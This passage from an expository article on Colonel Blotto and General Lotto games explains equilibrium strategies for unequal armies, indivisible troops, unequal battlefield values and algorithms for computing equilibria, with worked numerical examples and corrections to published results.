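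These couplings give the same expected score but can differ in how unevenly they divide the army. Laslier and Picard interpret the battlefields as voters and the armies as equal budgets that two parties promise to divide among the voters. Each voter chooses the party that offers more. In equilibrium, neither party offers any voter more than twice the average share. With 100 voters, the 20 smallest offers total 5.3% of the budget on average in the disk solution. If a party pairs the voters and draws each pair's offers independently, the 20 smallest total 4.1% on average.

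## Many equal battlefields and unequal armies

When the armies are equal, each player wins half the battlefields on average, however many there are. When they are unequal, the weaker player's share can depend on the number of battlefields. For example, an army of 0.15 facing an army of 1 wins none of the battlefields when there are six, but 7.5% of them on average when there are fourteen.

Gross and Wagner solved the game with unequal armies only for two battlefields. Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) write in *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security* that the game with three or more battlefields remained unsolved until Roberson's 2006 paper. The stronger army again has size 1, the weaker army has size b, and there are n ≥ 3 equal battlefields. The solution takes a different form in each of four ranges of the budget ratio b.

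| Budget ratio b | Weaker player's share of the battlefields |
|---|---:|
| Below 1/n | 0 |
| From 1/n to 1/(n − 1) | (2m − 2)/(mn²) |
| From 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²b) |
| From 2/n to 1 | b/2 |

In the second row, m is b/(1 − (n − 1)b), rounded up. With ten battlefields, the ranges meet at b = 0.1, 0.111 and 0.2.

### Weaker armies of at least 2/n

The stronger player can use the same strategy as in the game with equal armies, so the force on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/n. The weaker player leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws a force from the same uniform distribution. Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker player's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger player's, which puts some force on every battlefield, "complete coverage".

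Neither player can do better. As with equal armies, a force of y wins against the stronger player's strategy with probability at most ny/2, so an army of b wins at most a share b/2 of the battlefields on average. Against the weaker player's strategy, a force of x wins with probability at most (1 − b) + bnx/2. With a total force of 1 across n battlefields, the stronger player therefore wins at most n(1 − b) + nb/2 battlefields on average, which is a share of 1 − b/2. The two limits add up to 1, so each strategy holds the opponent to the value of the game.

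The weaker player sends troops to a fraction b of the battlefields. On those battlefields, both players' forces have the same distribution, so each player wins half the time. The weaker player therefore wins b/2 of all battlefields on average.

If nb is a whole number, the weaker player can choose nb battlefields at random and play an equal-army strategy on them. With b = 0.5 and ten battlefields, for example, they choose five and divide 0.5 among them, so that each receives a force uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. They win 2.5 of the ten battlefields on average.

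The coupling is more complicated if nb is not a whole number. At b = 0.55, Bichler and Ghosh's method selects five battlefields that receive uniform forces and a sixth that is empty half the time. To make the total exactly 0.55 on every draw, the method combines several battlefields into a group, draws one number for the group and divides it among its members. This leaves at most four random numbers to couple, however many battlefields there are.

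An extra troop is worth more to the weaker player than to the stronger one. With armies of 100 and 50, one more troop raises the weaker player's share from 25% to 25.5%. Giving that troop to the stronger player instead would raise their share by about half as much.

The proof uses only the average size of each army, so it also solves General Lotto. In that game, the same marginals form an equilibrium for every b up to 1, and the weaker player's share is b/2 regardless of the number of battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, credit this solution to Sahuguet and Persico (2006). In Blotto, the weaker player can use this solution only if b is at least 2/n.

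### Why smaller armies need another strategy

The General Lotto strategy sometimes sends almost 2/n to a single battlefield, which is more than the weaker player has if b is less than 2/n. For example, with ten battlefields and b = 0.15, the strategy would require sending forces of up to 0.2 to one battlefield.

Kovenock and Roberson explain that as the weaker player's army shrinks, the player concentrates it on fewer battlefields. The weaker player contests nb battlefields on average, which falls to two when b = 2/n. Below that point, the player would sometimes have to contest only one. But an army that always goes to one battlefield always arrives with the same force, b, and the stronger player can block it by sending slightly more.

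When b is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the weaker player therefore keeps contesting two battlefields, chosen at random, and splits their army between the two at a random point. They send no troops to a given battlefield with probability 1 − 2/n, and otherwise send a force uniformly distributed between 0 and b.

The stronger player has no reason to send more than b anywhere, beyond the tiny excess needed to break a tie. On each battlefield, they send exactly b with probability 2/(nb) − 1, which makes that battlefield safe, and otherwise draw a force uniformly between 0 and b. A force of y from the weaker player wins with probability (2 − 2/(nb)) × y/b. If the weaker player divides their whole army between two battlefields, they win 2 − 2/(nb) battlefields on average. Dividing this by n gives the share in the table.

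Take eight battlefields and b = 0.2. The stronger player can proceed as follows:

1. Choose two battlefields at random and send 0.2 to each.
2. Group the other six into three random pairs.
3. Divide 0.2 between the two battlefields in each pair, choosing a new random point each time.

This uses the whole army, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The weaker player wins 0.75 battlefields on average, a share of 9.4%. In General Lotto the share would be 10%.

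The stronger player could also send 0.2 to two random battlefields and 0.1 to each of the other six. The weaker player can send more than 0.1 to only one battlefield, and that force can win only at the six battlefields where the stronger player sent 0.1. The weaker player therefore still wins at most 0.75 battlefields on average, even though the stronger player now uses only two sizes of force.

Because of this freedom, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, withdrew the 2006 claim that the stronger player's marginals were unique in this range, but kept the claim for the weaker player. The correction did not change the equilibrium payoffs, but it moved the boundary case b = 2/n into this range. In that case, the stronger player can split their army evenly. With ten battlefields and b = 0.2, for example, they can send 0.1 to each, and the weaker player can win only one.

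Below 2/n, the half-and-half tie rule lets the weaker player send their whole army, b, to one battlefield and tie if the stronger player has sent exactly b there. One solution is to award such ties to the stronger player. Otherwise, the stronger player has to send slightly more than b to the safe battlefields, which leaves slightly less for the others. The stronger player can then guarantee a payoff as close as they like to the value, but not the value itself.

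### When the stronger player can cover all but one battlefield

If b is below 1/n, the stronger player can send more than b to every battlefield and win them all. If b is just above 1/n, the stronger player no longer has enough troops to do this, but can still match the weaker player's whole army on all but one battlefield.

With seven battlefields and b = 0.15, the stronger player would need 1.05 to match the weaker army everywhere, but has only 1. They can instead send 0.152 to each of six battlefields and the remaining 0.088 to the seventh, chosen at random. The weaker player can win only the lightly defended battlefield and can send more than 0.088 to only one place, so they pick the right one with probability at most 1/7.

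The weaker player can also guarantee this probability by sending all their troops to one random battlefield, because at least one of the seven must have less than 0.15 defending it. They win one seventh of a battlefield on average, which is 1/49, or about 2%, of the total.

This is similar to the hide-and-seek game on two battlefields. In general, after sending b to each battlefield but one, the stronger player has d = 1 − (n − 1)b left, and m is b/d, rounded up. The weaker player chooses two battlefields at random and divides their army into m − 1 equal parts. They send from 0 to m − 1 parts to the first battlefield, with each number equally likely, and the rest to the second.

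The stronger player also chooses two battlefields at random. They send b to each of the others and divide the remaining b + d between these two, sending j/(m + 1) of it to the first, where j is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to m. This creates m possible levels of defence. No matter how the weaker player divides their army, they can exceed a total of at most m − 1 levels across all battlefields. Each level they exceed adds 2/(mn) to the expected number of battlefields they win, so they win at most (2m − 2)/(mn) battlefields on average.

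Setting n = 2 in this formula gives the steps found for two battlefields, apart from ties at the boundaries. With more battlefields, the steps appear only in this narrow range. With seven battlefields, the weaker player's share jumps from 0 to 2.0% at b = 1/7, to 2.7% at b = 2/13, and to 3.1% at b = 3/19. The steps get smaller as b approaches 1/6, where the share reaches 4.1%. Beyond that point, the share rises smoothly.

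Gupta and colleagues point out that equal additions to the weaker army bring smaller and smaller gains as b rises from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n, and constant gains after that. With ten battlefields, a small addition to the weaker army just above b = 1/9 raises the weaker player's share by more than three times as much as the same addition above b = 0.2.

With indivisible troops, according to Dziubiński, the main cases still unsolved are those with b between about 1/n and 2/n.

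### An army of 0.15 on more and more battlefields

Suppose the armies stay at 1 and 0.15 while the number of equal battlefields increases.

| Battlefields | Weaker player's average wins | Weaker player's share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0.52 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| 11 | 0.79 | 7.2% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 7.4% |
| 13 | 0.97 | 7.5% |
| 14 | 1.05 | 7.5% |
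| 20 | 1.50 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 7.50 | 7.5% |

Once there are seven battlefields, the stronger player has too few troops to cover them all. Adding more spreads those troops thinner still, while the weaker player continues to concentrate theirs on two battlefields. With fourteen or more, the weaker player can use the General Lotto strategy and contest 15% of the battlefields on equal terms, however many there are.

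More battlefields therefore help the weaker player only until there are about 2/b of them. The share of battlefields that player wins never exceeds b/2. With b = 0.01, the weaker player needs more than 100 battlefields to win any, and reaches the maximum share of 0.5% at 200.

Going from two equal battlefields to three can lower the weaker player's share, but adding more after that never does. An army of 0.51, just past the first step on two battlefields, wins 25% of them on average but only 23.1% of three. An army of 0.6 gains from the third battlefield, which raises its share from 25% to 29.6%.

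### Choosing the number of battlefields

If the weaker player benefits from more battlefields, they may be willing to add some at a cost. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, studied a two-stage game in which each player can first add battlefields, at a cost, and then the two play Blotto on all the battlefields. In equilibrium, the weaker player adds battlefields if the armies are unequal enough, and the stronger player never does.

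The table for b = 0.15 shows why the number of battlefields the weaker player adds depends on how much they must give up for each one. Suppose the total value of all the battlefields stays fixed, and the weaker player can give up 1% of it to add a battlefield. Starting with seven, they would add two, because the eighth raises their share by 2.1 percentage points and the ninth by 1.6, but the tenth would raise it by only 0.9.

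A player who starts with very few battlefields may have to buy several before winning anything. At the same price, a weaker player with four battlefields should add five, paying 5% of the total value to win an expected 5.8%. Adding only one or two would be a waste, because the stronger player could still win everywhere. If the weaker player started with three battlefields, no number of additions would recover their cost.

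Gupta and colleagues make different assumptions about cost and value. In their model, two players fight a common adversary on separate sets of battlefields. Either player can add m battlefields at a cost of cm², where c is a constant, so each additional battlefield costs more than the last. The players can also transfer troops to each other before the adversary decides how to divide its army between them.

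In this model, each new battlefield adds value v to the total instead of taking a share of a fixed total, which changes who has a reason to add one. When b is above 2/n, a new battlefield is worth vb/2 to the weaker side and v(1 − b/2) to the stronger side, so the stronger side gains more.

Gupta and colleagues found equilibria in which the adversary has the smallest of the three armies and attacks only one of the two players. The other player wins every new battlefield unopposed, so they add battlefields as long as v exceeds the extra cost of the next one. With v = 2 and c = 0.5, the first costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5, so the player adds two. If c is greater than v, they add none.

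### When unused troops have value

In standard Blotto, troops have no use outside the game, so the stronger player loses nothing by sending all of them. Kvasov studied equal armies whose unused troops keep their value, and Roberson and Kvasov extended this to unequal armies. Kovenock and Roberson report that, if the armies are not too unequal, the players use the same strategies as in standard Blotto but may hold some troops back.

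Suppose one player has 100 divisible troops and the other has 40, and there are ten battlefields, each worth as much as 20 troops. If the weaker player sends all 40 and the stronger player sends A, then in the ordinary solution the stronger player wins battlefields worth 200 × (1 − 20/A) on average. The stronger player's gain, after subtracting the A troops sent, is highest when A is the square root of 4,000, or about 63.

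The stronger player therefore keeps 37 troops at home. The weaker player sends all 40, because each is worth more on the battlefields than at home. The effective budget ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.63, and the weaker player's share rises from 20% to 32%.

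## Troops that cannot be divided

When the armies are equal, making troops indivisible changes the best strategies but not the value of the game. When the armies are unequal, it can also change the value, and in the solved cases this change never helps the stronger player.

### From Colonel Blotto to General Lotto and back

In 2008, Hart solved every equal-army game with whole troops using two related games. The first, Colonel Lotto, removes the choice of battlefield. Each player divides their troops into n forces, which are then paired at random with the opponent's forces. The divisions (3,2,1) and (1,3,2) therefore become the same strategy, which leaves 7 strategies instead of 28 for six troops on three battlefields, and 30 instead of 1,001 for ten troops on five.

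A Blotto player can get the same effect by shuffling, which means choosing a division and then assigning its forces to the battlefields in random order. Once one player shuffles, the order of the other player's forces makes no difference. Each player can therefore guarantee as much in Blotto as in Colonel Lotto, so the two games have the same value.

Hart (2015), in *Game Theoretical Snapshots*, describes Colonel Lotto with marbles for troops and urns for battlefields. Each player distributes marbles among identical urns, one urn is chosen at random, and the player who put more marbles in it wins. A division therefore matters only through how likely each number of marbles is to come up. The second game, General Lotto, requires only that these numbers average to the number of troops per battlefield.

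To use a General Lotto distribution in Colonel Blotto, a player has to reproduce it by dividing a fixed number of troops among the battlefields. The distribution is feasible if some mixture of divisions, each using exactly the available troops, contains every troop number with the right frequency. Randomly shuffling the numbers in each division across the battlefields then gives every battlefield that distribution.

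### Even numbers and odd numbers

Suppose each army has m troops per battlefield, where m is a whole number, and the opponent sends y troops to a battlefield with probability P(y). Sending y + 1 troops instead of y turns a tie into a win if the opponent sent y, and a loss into a tie if the opponent sent y + 1. The extra troop therefore adds P(y) + P(y + 1) to the expected score.

If every extra troop adds the same amount, moving troops between battlefields gains nothing. This requires P(0) + P(1), P(1) + P(2), P(2) + P(3) and so on to be equal, so all the even numbers must have one probability and all the odd numbers another. At the two extremes, a player uses only even numbers or only odd ones:

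- In the even-number distribution, 0, 2, 4, …, 2m each have probability 1/(m + 1).
- In the odd-number distribution, 1, 3, 5, …, 2m − 1 each have probability 1/m.

Both average m. A force of y scores at most (y − m)/(m + 1) against the first and at most (y − m)/m against the second. An opponent who averages m troops per battlefield can therefore at best break even.

An army can be divided to produce these distributions only if its total, T, has the right parity. A sum of even numbers is even, so the even-number distribution requires T to be even. A sum of n odd numbers has the same parity as n, so the odd-number distribution requires T and n to be both even or both odd. Hart proved that these conditions are also sufficient.

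| Battlefields | Troops per battlefield | Feasible distributions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even or odd | Both | Blotto(120,6) |
| Odd | Odd | Odd numbers only | Blotto(5,5) |
| Odd | Even | Even numbers only | Blotto(10,5) |

At least one distribution is always feasible. As with divisible troops, the player can build it from pairs of battlefields, plus a group of three if n is odd. In Blotto(120,6), for example, they can draw an odd number x from 1 to 39, then send x troops to each of three battlefields and 40 − x to each of the other three. This strategy uses only 20 ways of dividing the troops, but no opponent can beat it on average. In Blotto(6,3), choosing among (0,2,4), (2,4,0) and (4,0,2) with equal probability is also unbeatable on average.

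If the troops do not divide evenly among the battlefields, the player combines even and odd numbers. In Blotto(5,3), the player can use (3,2,0) half of the time and (3,1,1) the other half, assigning the numbers to battlefields at random. Each battlefield then gets 0 or 2 troops with probability 1/6 each, and 1 or 3 troops with probability 1/3 each. Each of the first three troops the opponent sends to a battlefield adds 1/2 to the opponent's score there, and a fourth adds less, so an opponent with five troops can at best break even.

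### Five or ten troops on five battlefields

In Blotto(5,5), the odd-number distribution contains only the number 1, so the player sends one troop to each battlefield. This is an equilibrium without randomness, for the same reason that (1,1,1) is safe in Blotto(3,3).

Shuffling (2,1,1,1,0) across the battlefields is also optimal. On each battlefield, the opponent then scores on average −4/5 with no troops, 0 with one, 4/5 with two and 1 with more, so an opponent with five troops cannot average more than zero in total. The shuffling is essential here, because an opponent who knew the order would send (0,2,1,1,1) and win 2–1.

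Shuffling (2,2,1,0,0) also works. A division with three or more troops on one battlefield, such as (3,1,1,0,0), is never part of an optimal strategy, because it always leaves more battlefields empty than it can win against (1,1,1,1,1).

These strategies are all mixtures of the odd-number and even-number distributions. In 2017, Dziubiński worked out which mixtures are feasible when the troops divide evenly among the battlefields. If n is even, all mixtures are feasible. If n is odd, every division of an odd number of troops contains at least one odd number, and every division of an even number of troops contains at least one even number. The distribution with the same parity as the army must therefore have a weight of at least 1/n. The shuffled (2,2,1,0,0) is exactly at this limit.

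Doubling each army to ten troops removes the pure equilibrium, because an opponent can beat any single division, even two troops on every battlefield. The odd-number distribution, which would send one or three troops to each battlefield, is impossible here because five odd numbers cannot add up to ten.

In every optimal strategy for Blotto(10,5), the player sends 0, 2 and 4 troops equally often across the five battlefields, sends 1 and 3 equally often, and never sends 5 or more. At least one force in every division is even, so 0, 2 and 4 must each make up at least 1/15 of the forces. The player must therefore sometimes leave a battlefield empty. The table gives three optimal strategies.

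| Divisions to shuffle | Frequency of 0, 2 and 4 (each) | Frequency of 1 and 3 (each) |
|---|---:|---:|
| (4,3,2,1,0) every time | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| (4,4,2,0,0) two thirds of the time, (4,2,2,2,0) one third | 1/3 | 0 |
| (3,3,3,1,0), (3,3,2,1,1) and (4,3,1,1,1), one third each | 1/15 | 2/5 |

Only (4,3,2,1,0) is optimal when shuffled by itself, because no other division of ten contains the required numbers equally often. The player doesn't need all 120 orders of this division, because its five rotations, from (4,3,2,1,0) to (0,4,3,2,1), already send every number from 0 to 4 to each battlefield equally often.

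Placing two troops on every battlefield can still be part of an optimal mixed strategy. For example, a player can play (2,2,2,2,2) with probability 1/6 and a random ordering of (4,4,2,0,0) with probability 5/6.

### Three troops against two

The smallest interesting case with unequal armies is three troops against two on two battlefields. The table shows the number of battlefields the stronger player wins minus the number they lose.

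| Stronger player's division | Against (2,0) | Against (1,1) | Against (0,2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (3,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the weaker player tosses a coin between (2,0) and (0,2), every row averages 1/2. If the stronger player tosses a coin between (2,1) and (1,2), they average at least 1/2 against every column. The stronger player is therefore half a battlefield ahead on average. Dziubiński divides this lead by the number of battlefields, which gives a value of 1/4 and matches the share of 5/8 given earlier. The rest of this section uses Dziubiński's scale.

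With divisible troops, the value would be 1/3. The stronger player could choose among (2.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2.5), each of which wins both battlefields against one of the weaker player's three divisions. The stronger player can never win both battlefields with whole troops.

### Twelve troops against eight

Suppose now that the stronger player has A troops, the weaker player has B, and there are n battlefields. The stronger player can send q troops to every battlefield, where q is A/n rounded down, and has R troops left over. Dziubiński (2025) found that if R is not zero, and B is even and between 2q and nq, the value is

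(A − B)/A − (B/A) × R(n − R) / [(A − R)(A + n − R)].

The first term is the value with divisible troops. The second is what the stronger player loses because their army does not divide evenly. This loss depends on R(n − R), which is zero when there is no remainder and largest when R is half of n. For three troops against two, R is 1 and the formula gives 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

Take twelve troops against eight on five battlefields. Here q = 2 and R = 2, so the value is

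1/3 − (2/3) × 6/150 = 23/75.

This is about 0.307, compared with 0.333 for divisible troops. The players can use these strategies, shuffling each division:

- The stronger player chooses (4,4,2,1,1) half of the time, (4,3,3,1,1) a third of the time and (3,3,3,2,1) a sixth of the time.
- The weaker player chooses (4,4,0,0,0) a third of the time and (4,2,2,0,0) two thirds of the time.

The table shows the average score from sending each number of troops to one battlefield against the other player's strategy.

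| Troops sent | Stronger player's score | Weaker player's score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −8/15 | −1 |
| 1 | −1/15 | −19/30 |
| 2 | 3/15 | −4/30 |
| 3 | 7/15 | 7/30 |
| 4 | 11/15 | 22/30 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The stronger player does best by sending at least one troop to every battlefield, because the first troop on a battlefield adds 7/15 to their score and each of the next four adds 4/15. With all twelve troops, their total score is at most 5 × (−1/15) + 7 × 4/15 = 23/15, or 23/75 per battlefield.

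For the weaker player, the first troop on a battlefield adds 11/30 and the second adds 15/30, and the third and fourth repeat the pattern, so troops are worth more in pairs. Placing no troops would score −5. Four pairs add 104/30, for a total of −46/30, or −23/75 per battlefield. Since the two limits match, these strategies are an equilibrium.

A ninth troop would be unpaired and would add only 11/30 of a battlefield to the weaker player's score. A tenth would then add 15/30.

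To solve such cases, Dziubiński used a version of General Lotto in which the weaker player must choose an odd number with probability at least 1/n, since an odd army always contains at least one odd force. If R is not zero, and B is odd and between 2q and nq, this adds

min(R, n − R) / [(A − R)(A + n − R)]

to the first formula. The theorem as printed has the larger of R and n − R instead of the smaller, but its proof leads to the smaller.

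The case of four troops against three on three battlefields confirms this. The stronger player can assign (2,1,1) to the battlefields in random order, and the weaker player can do the same with (2,1,0). Comparing these with the other divisions shows that neither player can do better by switching, and the value is 2/9. The printed formula would give 5/18, more than the 1/4 the stronger player would get with divisible troops. With the smaller number, the formula never gives the stronger player more than divisible troops would.

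The remainder and the parity of the weaker army no longer matter when the stronger army divides evenly and A and n are both even or both odd. The stronger player can then use the odd-number distribution. As long as B is at least 2q − 2, the value is (A − B)/A, as with divisible troops.

### Solved and unsolved cases

The table covers games with at least three battlefields. Hart solved the games in the first two rows, and Dziubiński's 2025 paper covers most of the others. The ranges resemble Roberson's for divisible troops.

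| Weaker army | Further condition | Value for the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| B = A | None | 0 |
| nq < B < A | None | (A − B)/(n(q + 1)) |
| 2q ≤ B ≤ nq | R > 0, B even | First formula |
| 2q < B ≤ nq | R > 0, B odd, apart from the next row | First formula plus the odd-army term |
| 7 against 5; 13 against 9 or 11; 19 against 13, 15 or 17 | n = 3 | Left open by Dziubiński |
| 2q − 2 ≤ B < A | R = 0, A and n both even or both odd | (A − B)/A |
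| 2q − 2 ≤ B < A, with B > q | R = 0, A even, n odd | No general formula |
| q < B < 2q | R > 0 | Unsolved |
| q < B < 2q − 2 | R = 0 | Unsolved |
| B = q | q ≤ 2 or R ≥ n − 2 | 1 − (n − R)/n² |
| B = q | q ≥ 3 and R ≤ n − 3 | No general formula |
| B < q | None | 1 |

The six exceptions with three battlefields arise because the stronger player's usual distribution is not feasible. With seven troops, it would contain twice as many fours as twos and no zeros. But the only way to divide seven into three non-zero forces including a four is (4,2,1), which also contains a two, so there cannot be more fours than twos.

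The smallest exception, seven troops against five, is still easy to solve by hand. The stronger player chooses (3,2,2) or (3,3,1) with equal probability and assigns the three numbers to the battlefields in random order. The weaker player does the same with (4,1,0) and (3,2,0). The value is 5/18, the same value the formula for odd armies would give.

In the introduction, Dziubiński lists armies with an even number of troops on an odd number of battlefields as solved when the troops divide evenly, but none of the paper's theorems covers this case. With six troops against five on three battlefields, the stronger player can't use the odd-number distribution because three odd numbers can't add up to six. Their best strategy is to shuffle (3,2,1) across the battlefields two thirds of the time and (3,3,0) the rest of the time. The weaker player shuffles (3,2,0) and (4,1,0) in the same proportions.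 The value of the game is 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 0.167 for divisible troops.

If B = q, the weaker player has just enough troops to tie one battlefield when the stronger player spreads their army as evenly as possible. In Dziubiński's solution, the stronger player divides their army this way and assigns the groups to battlefields at random, while the weaker player sends everything to one random battlefield. With twelve troops against two on five battlefields, for example, the stronger player shuffles (3,3,2,2,2). The weaker player ties the battlefield they choose with probability 3/5 and always loses the other four, so the value is 22/25.

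Dziubiński presents this as the solution for every game with B = q, but it fails in some larger games. With nine troops against three on three battlefields, the stronger player would send (3,3,3) under this solution, and the value would be 2/3. But if the weaker player sends all three troops to a random battlefield, the stronger player can average 7/9 by sending (4,4,1), which wins all three battlefields two thirds of the time and otherwise wins two and loses one.

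In the actual equilibrium, the stronger player plays (3,3,3) a quarter of the time and (4,4,1) in random order the rest of the time. The weaker player plays (3,0,0) three quarters of the time and (2,1,0) the rest of the time, both in random order. The value of the game is 3/4.

Algorithms can compute the value of any particular game in the unsolved ranges. But Dziubiński points out that using them to find effects such as those of parity and remainders would require solving games for a wide range of army sizes and numbers of battlefields.

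## Battlefields of unequal value and the computation of equilibria

When battlefields differ in value, a player can no longer divide an army and assign the parts to battlefields at random, because the more valuable battlefields warrant more troops. Suppose battlefield i is worth vᵢ to both players and the values add up to 1. The stronger army again has size 1, the weaker army has size b, and both are divisible.

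In General Lotto, the solution for equal battlefields extends to unequal ones if the forces are scaled to each battlefield's value. The stronger player sends battlefield i a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 2vᵢ. The weaker player leaves it empty with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws from the same distribution. On average, both players therefore divide their armies in proportion to value. Kovenock and Roberson show that these equilibrium marginals are unique.

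The weaker player's share is b/2, as with equal battlefields, and the same proof works. A force of y from the weaker player wins battlefield i with probability at most y/(2vᵢ). Winning is worth vᵢ, so the value cancels out and the force earns at most y/2 on average. Within the range, a troop therefore earns the same on any battlefield.

### When the marginals fit the budget

Perchet and colleagues proved that both players can couple these marginals into Blotto strategies exactly when the largest vᵢ is at most b/2. As with equal battlefields, the largest force the marginals assign to any battlefield, here twice the largest vᵢ, cannot exceed the weaker army.

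Perchet and colleagues adapted a theorem from probability theory about forces that are sometimes zero and otherwise uniform between zero and some maximum. Such forces can be drawn together so that they always add up to their average total if and only if none of them can exceed that total. The condition is clearly necessary, but it is less obvious that it is sufficient. With n equal battlefields, the condition becomes b ≥ 2/n, as before.

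Suppose armies of 60 and 40 meet on five battlefields worth 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 12. The most valuable battlefield is worth a third of the total, and b/2 is also a third, so the condition just holds. The stronger player's force on each battlefield should be uniformly distributed between 0 and ten times the battlefield's value, so it ranges up to 40 on the first and up to 30 on the second. The weaker player should use the same ranges but leave each battlefield empty a third of the time.

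The battlefields form three groups of equal value: the 4 alone, the 3 with the 1, and the two 2s. The weaker player can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Abandon one group at random.
2. Draw a number U between 0 and 40, send U troops to one of the remaining groups and 40 − U to the other.
3. Divide each group's troops among its battlefields in proportion to their values.

If the player abandons the two battlefields worth 2 and draws 12 troops for the battlefield worth 4, the other group gets 28, split into 21 and 7. These three forces win with probabilities 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, so the player's expected winnings are 1.2 + 2.1 + 0.7 = 4, a third of the total value. The stronger player can treat the groups as three equal battlefields, use the disk solution or any other coupling for that game, and then divide each group's troops in the same way.

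If the weaker army is reduced to 36, the condition fails, because b/2 is 0.3 and the first battlefield is still worth a third of the total. The General Lotto marginals would sometimes require more than 36 troops there. The stronger player can still use the old strategy to limit the weaker player to 3.6 of the 12 points. The weaker player can guarantee 3.56 by scaling all the forces in their old strategy down by 10%. The value of the game lies between these figures, so the failure lowers the weaker player's payoff very little here.

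Unequal values matter more when one battlefield dominates. If the armies are equal and one battlefield is worth 0.6 of the total value, each player should send all their troops there. They then tie on every battlefield and each get half the total value. A player who sent fewer troops would lose the 0.6 and could win at most 0.4 elsewhere.

### Earlier solutions for unequal values

For equal armies, Kovenock and Roberson list solutions by Gross (1950) and Laslier (2002) and partial results by Thomas. Thomas's *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* generalises the geometric construction of Laslier and Picard. It replaces the regular polygon of the disk solution with an irregular one whose sides all touch the same circle and have lengths proportional to the battlefield values. The player chooses a point with the sphere as before and measures its distance from each side.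 The force on a battlefield is proportional to this distance times the length of the side. Each product is twice the area of the triangle joining the point to that side, so the products always add up to the same total.

Such a polygon does not always exist. If it has four sides, the two pairs of opposite sides must have the same total length. Values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 work if 0.4 is opposite 0.1, but 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05 do not work in any order. Finding a suitable order is similar to the partitioning problem in computer science, which asks whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. A coupling exists for both sets of values because no battlefield is worth more than half the total. For the second set, though, the player has to build it without a polygon.

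For unequal armies, Kovenock and Roberson's result requires each value to occur on at least 2/b battlefields. The player can then give each set of identical battlefields a fixed share of the army and treat that set as a separate game. When b = 2/3, each value must occur on at least three battlefields, so the result does not cover the example with values 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1.

### When the players disagree about values

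If a battlefield can be worth more to one player than to the other, the game is no longer constant-sum, and different equilibria can give different payoffs. Kovenock and Roberson give an example with equal armies. The players agree on the value of a tenth of the battlefields, and each values a different half of the rest nine times as much as the other player does.

They found five General Lotto equilibria. In the most even one, each player gets 82% of the total value by their own valuation. In the most lopsided ones, one player gets 93% and the other 54%. The less successful player almost never attacks the battlefields the opponent prizes, so the opponent can hold them with few troops and use the rest to contest the less successful player's favourites, which the opponent does 69% of the time. With 300 battlefields, all five sets of marginals meet Kovenock and Roberson's condition for Blotto.

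A player therefore needs to know which equilibrium the opponent is playing. This is never necessary when the players agree about values, and the rest of this section returns to that case.

### Algorithms for whole troops

A computer could in principle solve the game with T whole troops and n battlefields by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The player chooses a probability for each division of the troops to maximise the payoff they can guarantee, with one constraint for every division the opponent might use. Blotto(120,6), which has 120 troops and 6 battlefields, requires over 234 million probabilities and as many constraints.

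Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, gave the first method for computing equilibria that runs in time polynomial in the numbers of troops and battlefields, whatever the battlefield values. They described a strategy by its marginals, the probabilities of placing each number of troops on each battlefield, instead of by a probability for each division of the troops. A strategy in Blotto(120,6) then needs only 726 numbers.

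The number of constraints is still enormous, because the marginals must come from a real mixed strategy and must do well against every opposing division. Ahmadinejad and colleagues handled this with the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain the solution. The method only needs a way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates, so the constraints don't all have to be listed.

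Finding a violated payoff constraint means finding the opponent's best reply to the proposed marginals. Dynamic programming does this one battlefield at a time. It computes the most the opponent can earn on the first battlefield with each number of troops, then uses those results to compute the most they can earn on the first two, and so on. A similar calculation checks whether the marginals come from a mixed strategy.

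The method was too slow to use. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, replaced it with a linear program small enough to write out in full. They represent a division of troops as a path through a grid of points, where each point records how many troops the player has used so far. The division (3,2,1), for example, starts at 0 and passes through 3 and 5 to reach 6. A mixed strategy spreads probability over many such paths, forming a flow. A flow represents a real strategy if the same amount enters and leaves every point between the start and the end, and the total is 1.

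The opponent's best reply is the most profitable path through their own grid, which also takes few constraints to describe. The whole program has on the order of T²n variables and constraints. Behnezhad and colleagues proved that any linear program for the general problem needs at least this many constraints, up to a constant factor.

On a dual-core computer, their program took 3.6 seconds for 20 troops a side on ten battlefields, and a little over nine minutes for 30 troops a side on 20 battlefields. In the larger game, each player can divide the troops in about 19 trillion ways. With equal battlefields, the payoffs were close to those Roberson found for divisible troops, especially when there were many troops per battlefield.

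*Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates repeated play. In each round, both players choose a division of their troops at random, favouring those that would have done well in earlier rounds. In a zero-sum game, the mixture of divisions each player has used over many rounds approaches an equilibrium strategy.

For example, suppose the opponent plays (2,2,2) in the first round of Blotto(6,3), and each battlefield won doubles a division's weight while each one lost halves it. Then (3,3,0), which would have won 2–1, has a weight of 2, and (6,0,0), which would have lost 2–1, has a weight of 1/2. The player is therefore four times as likely to choose (3,3,0) as (6,0,0) in the next round.

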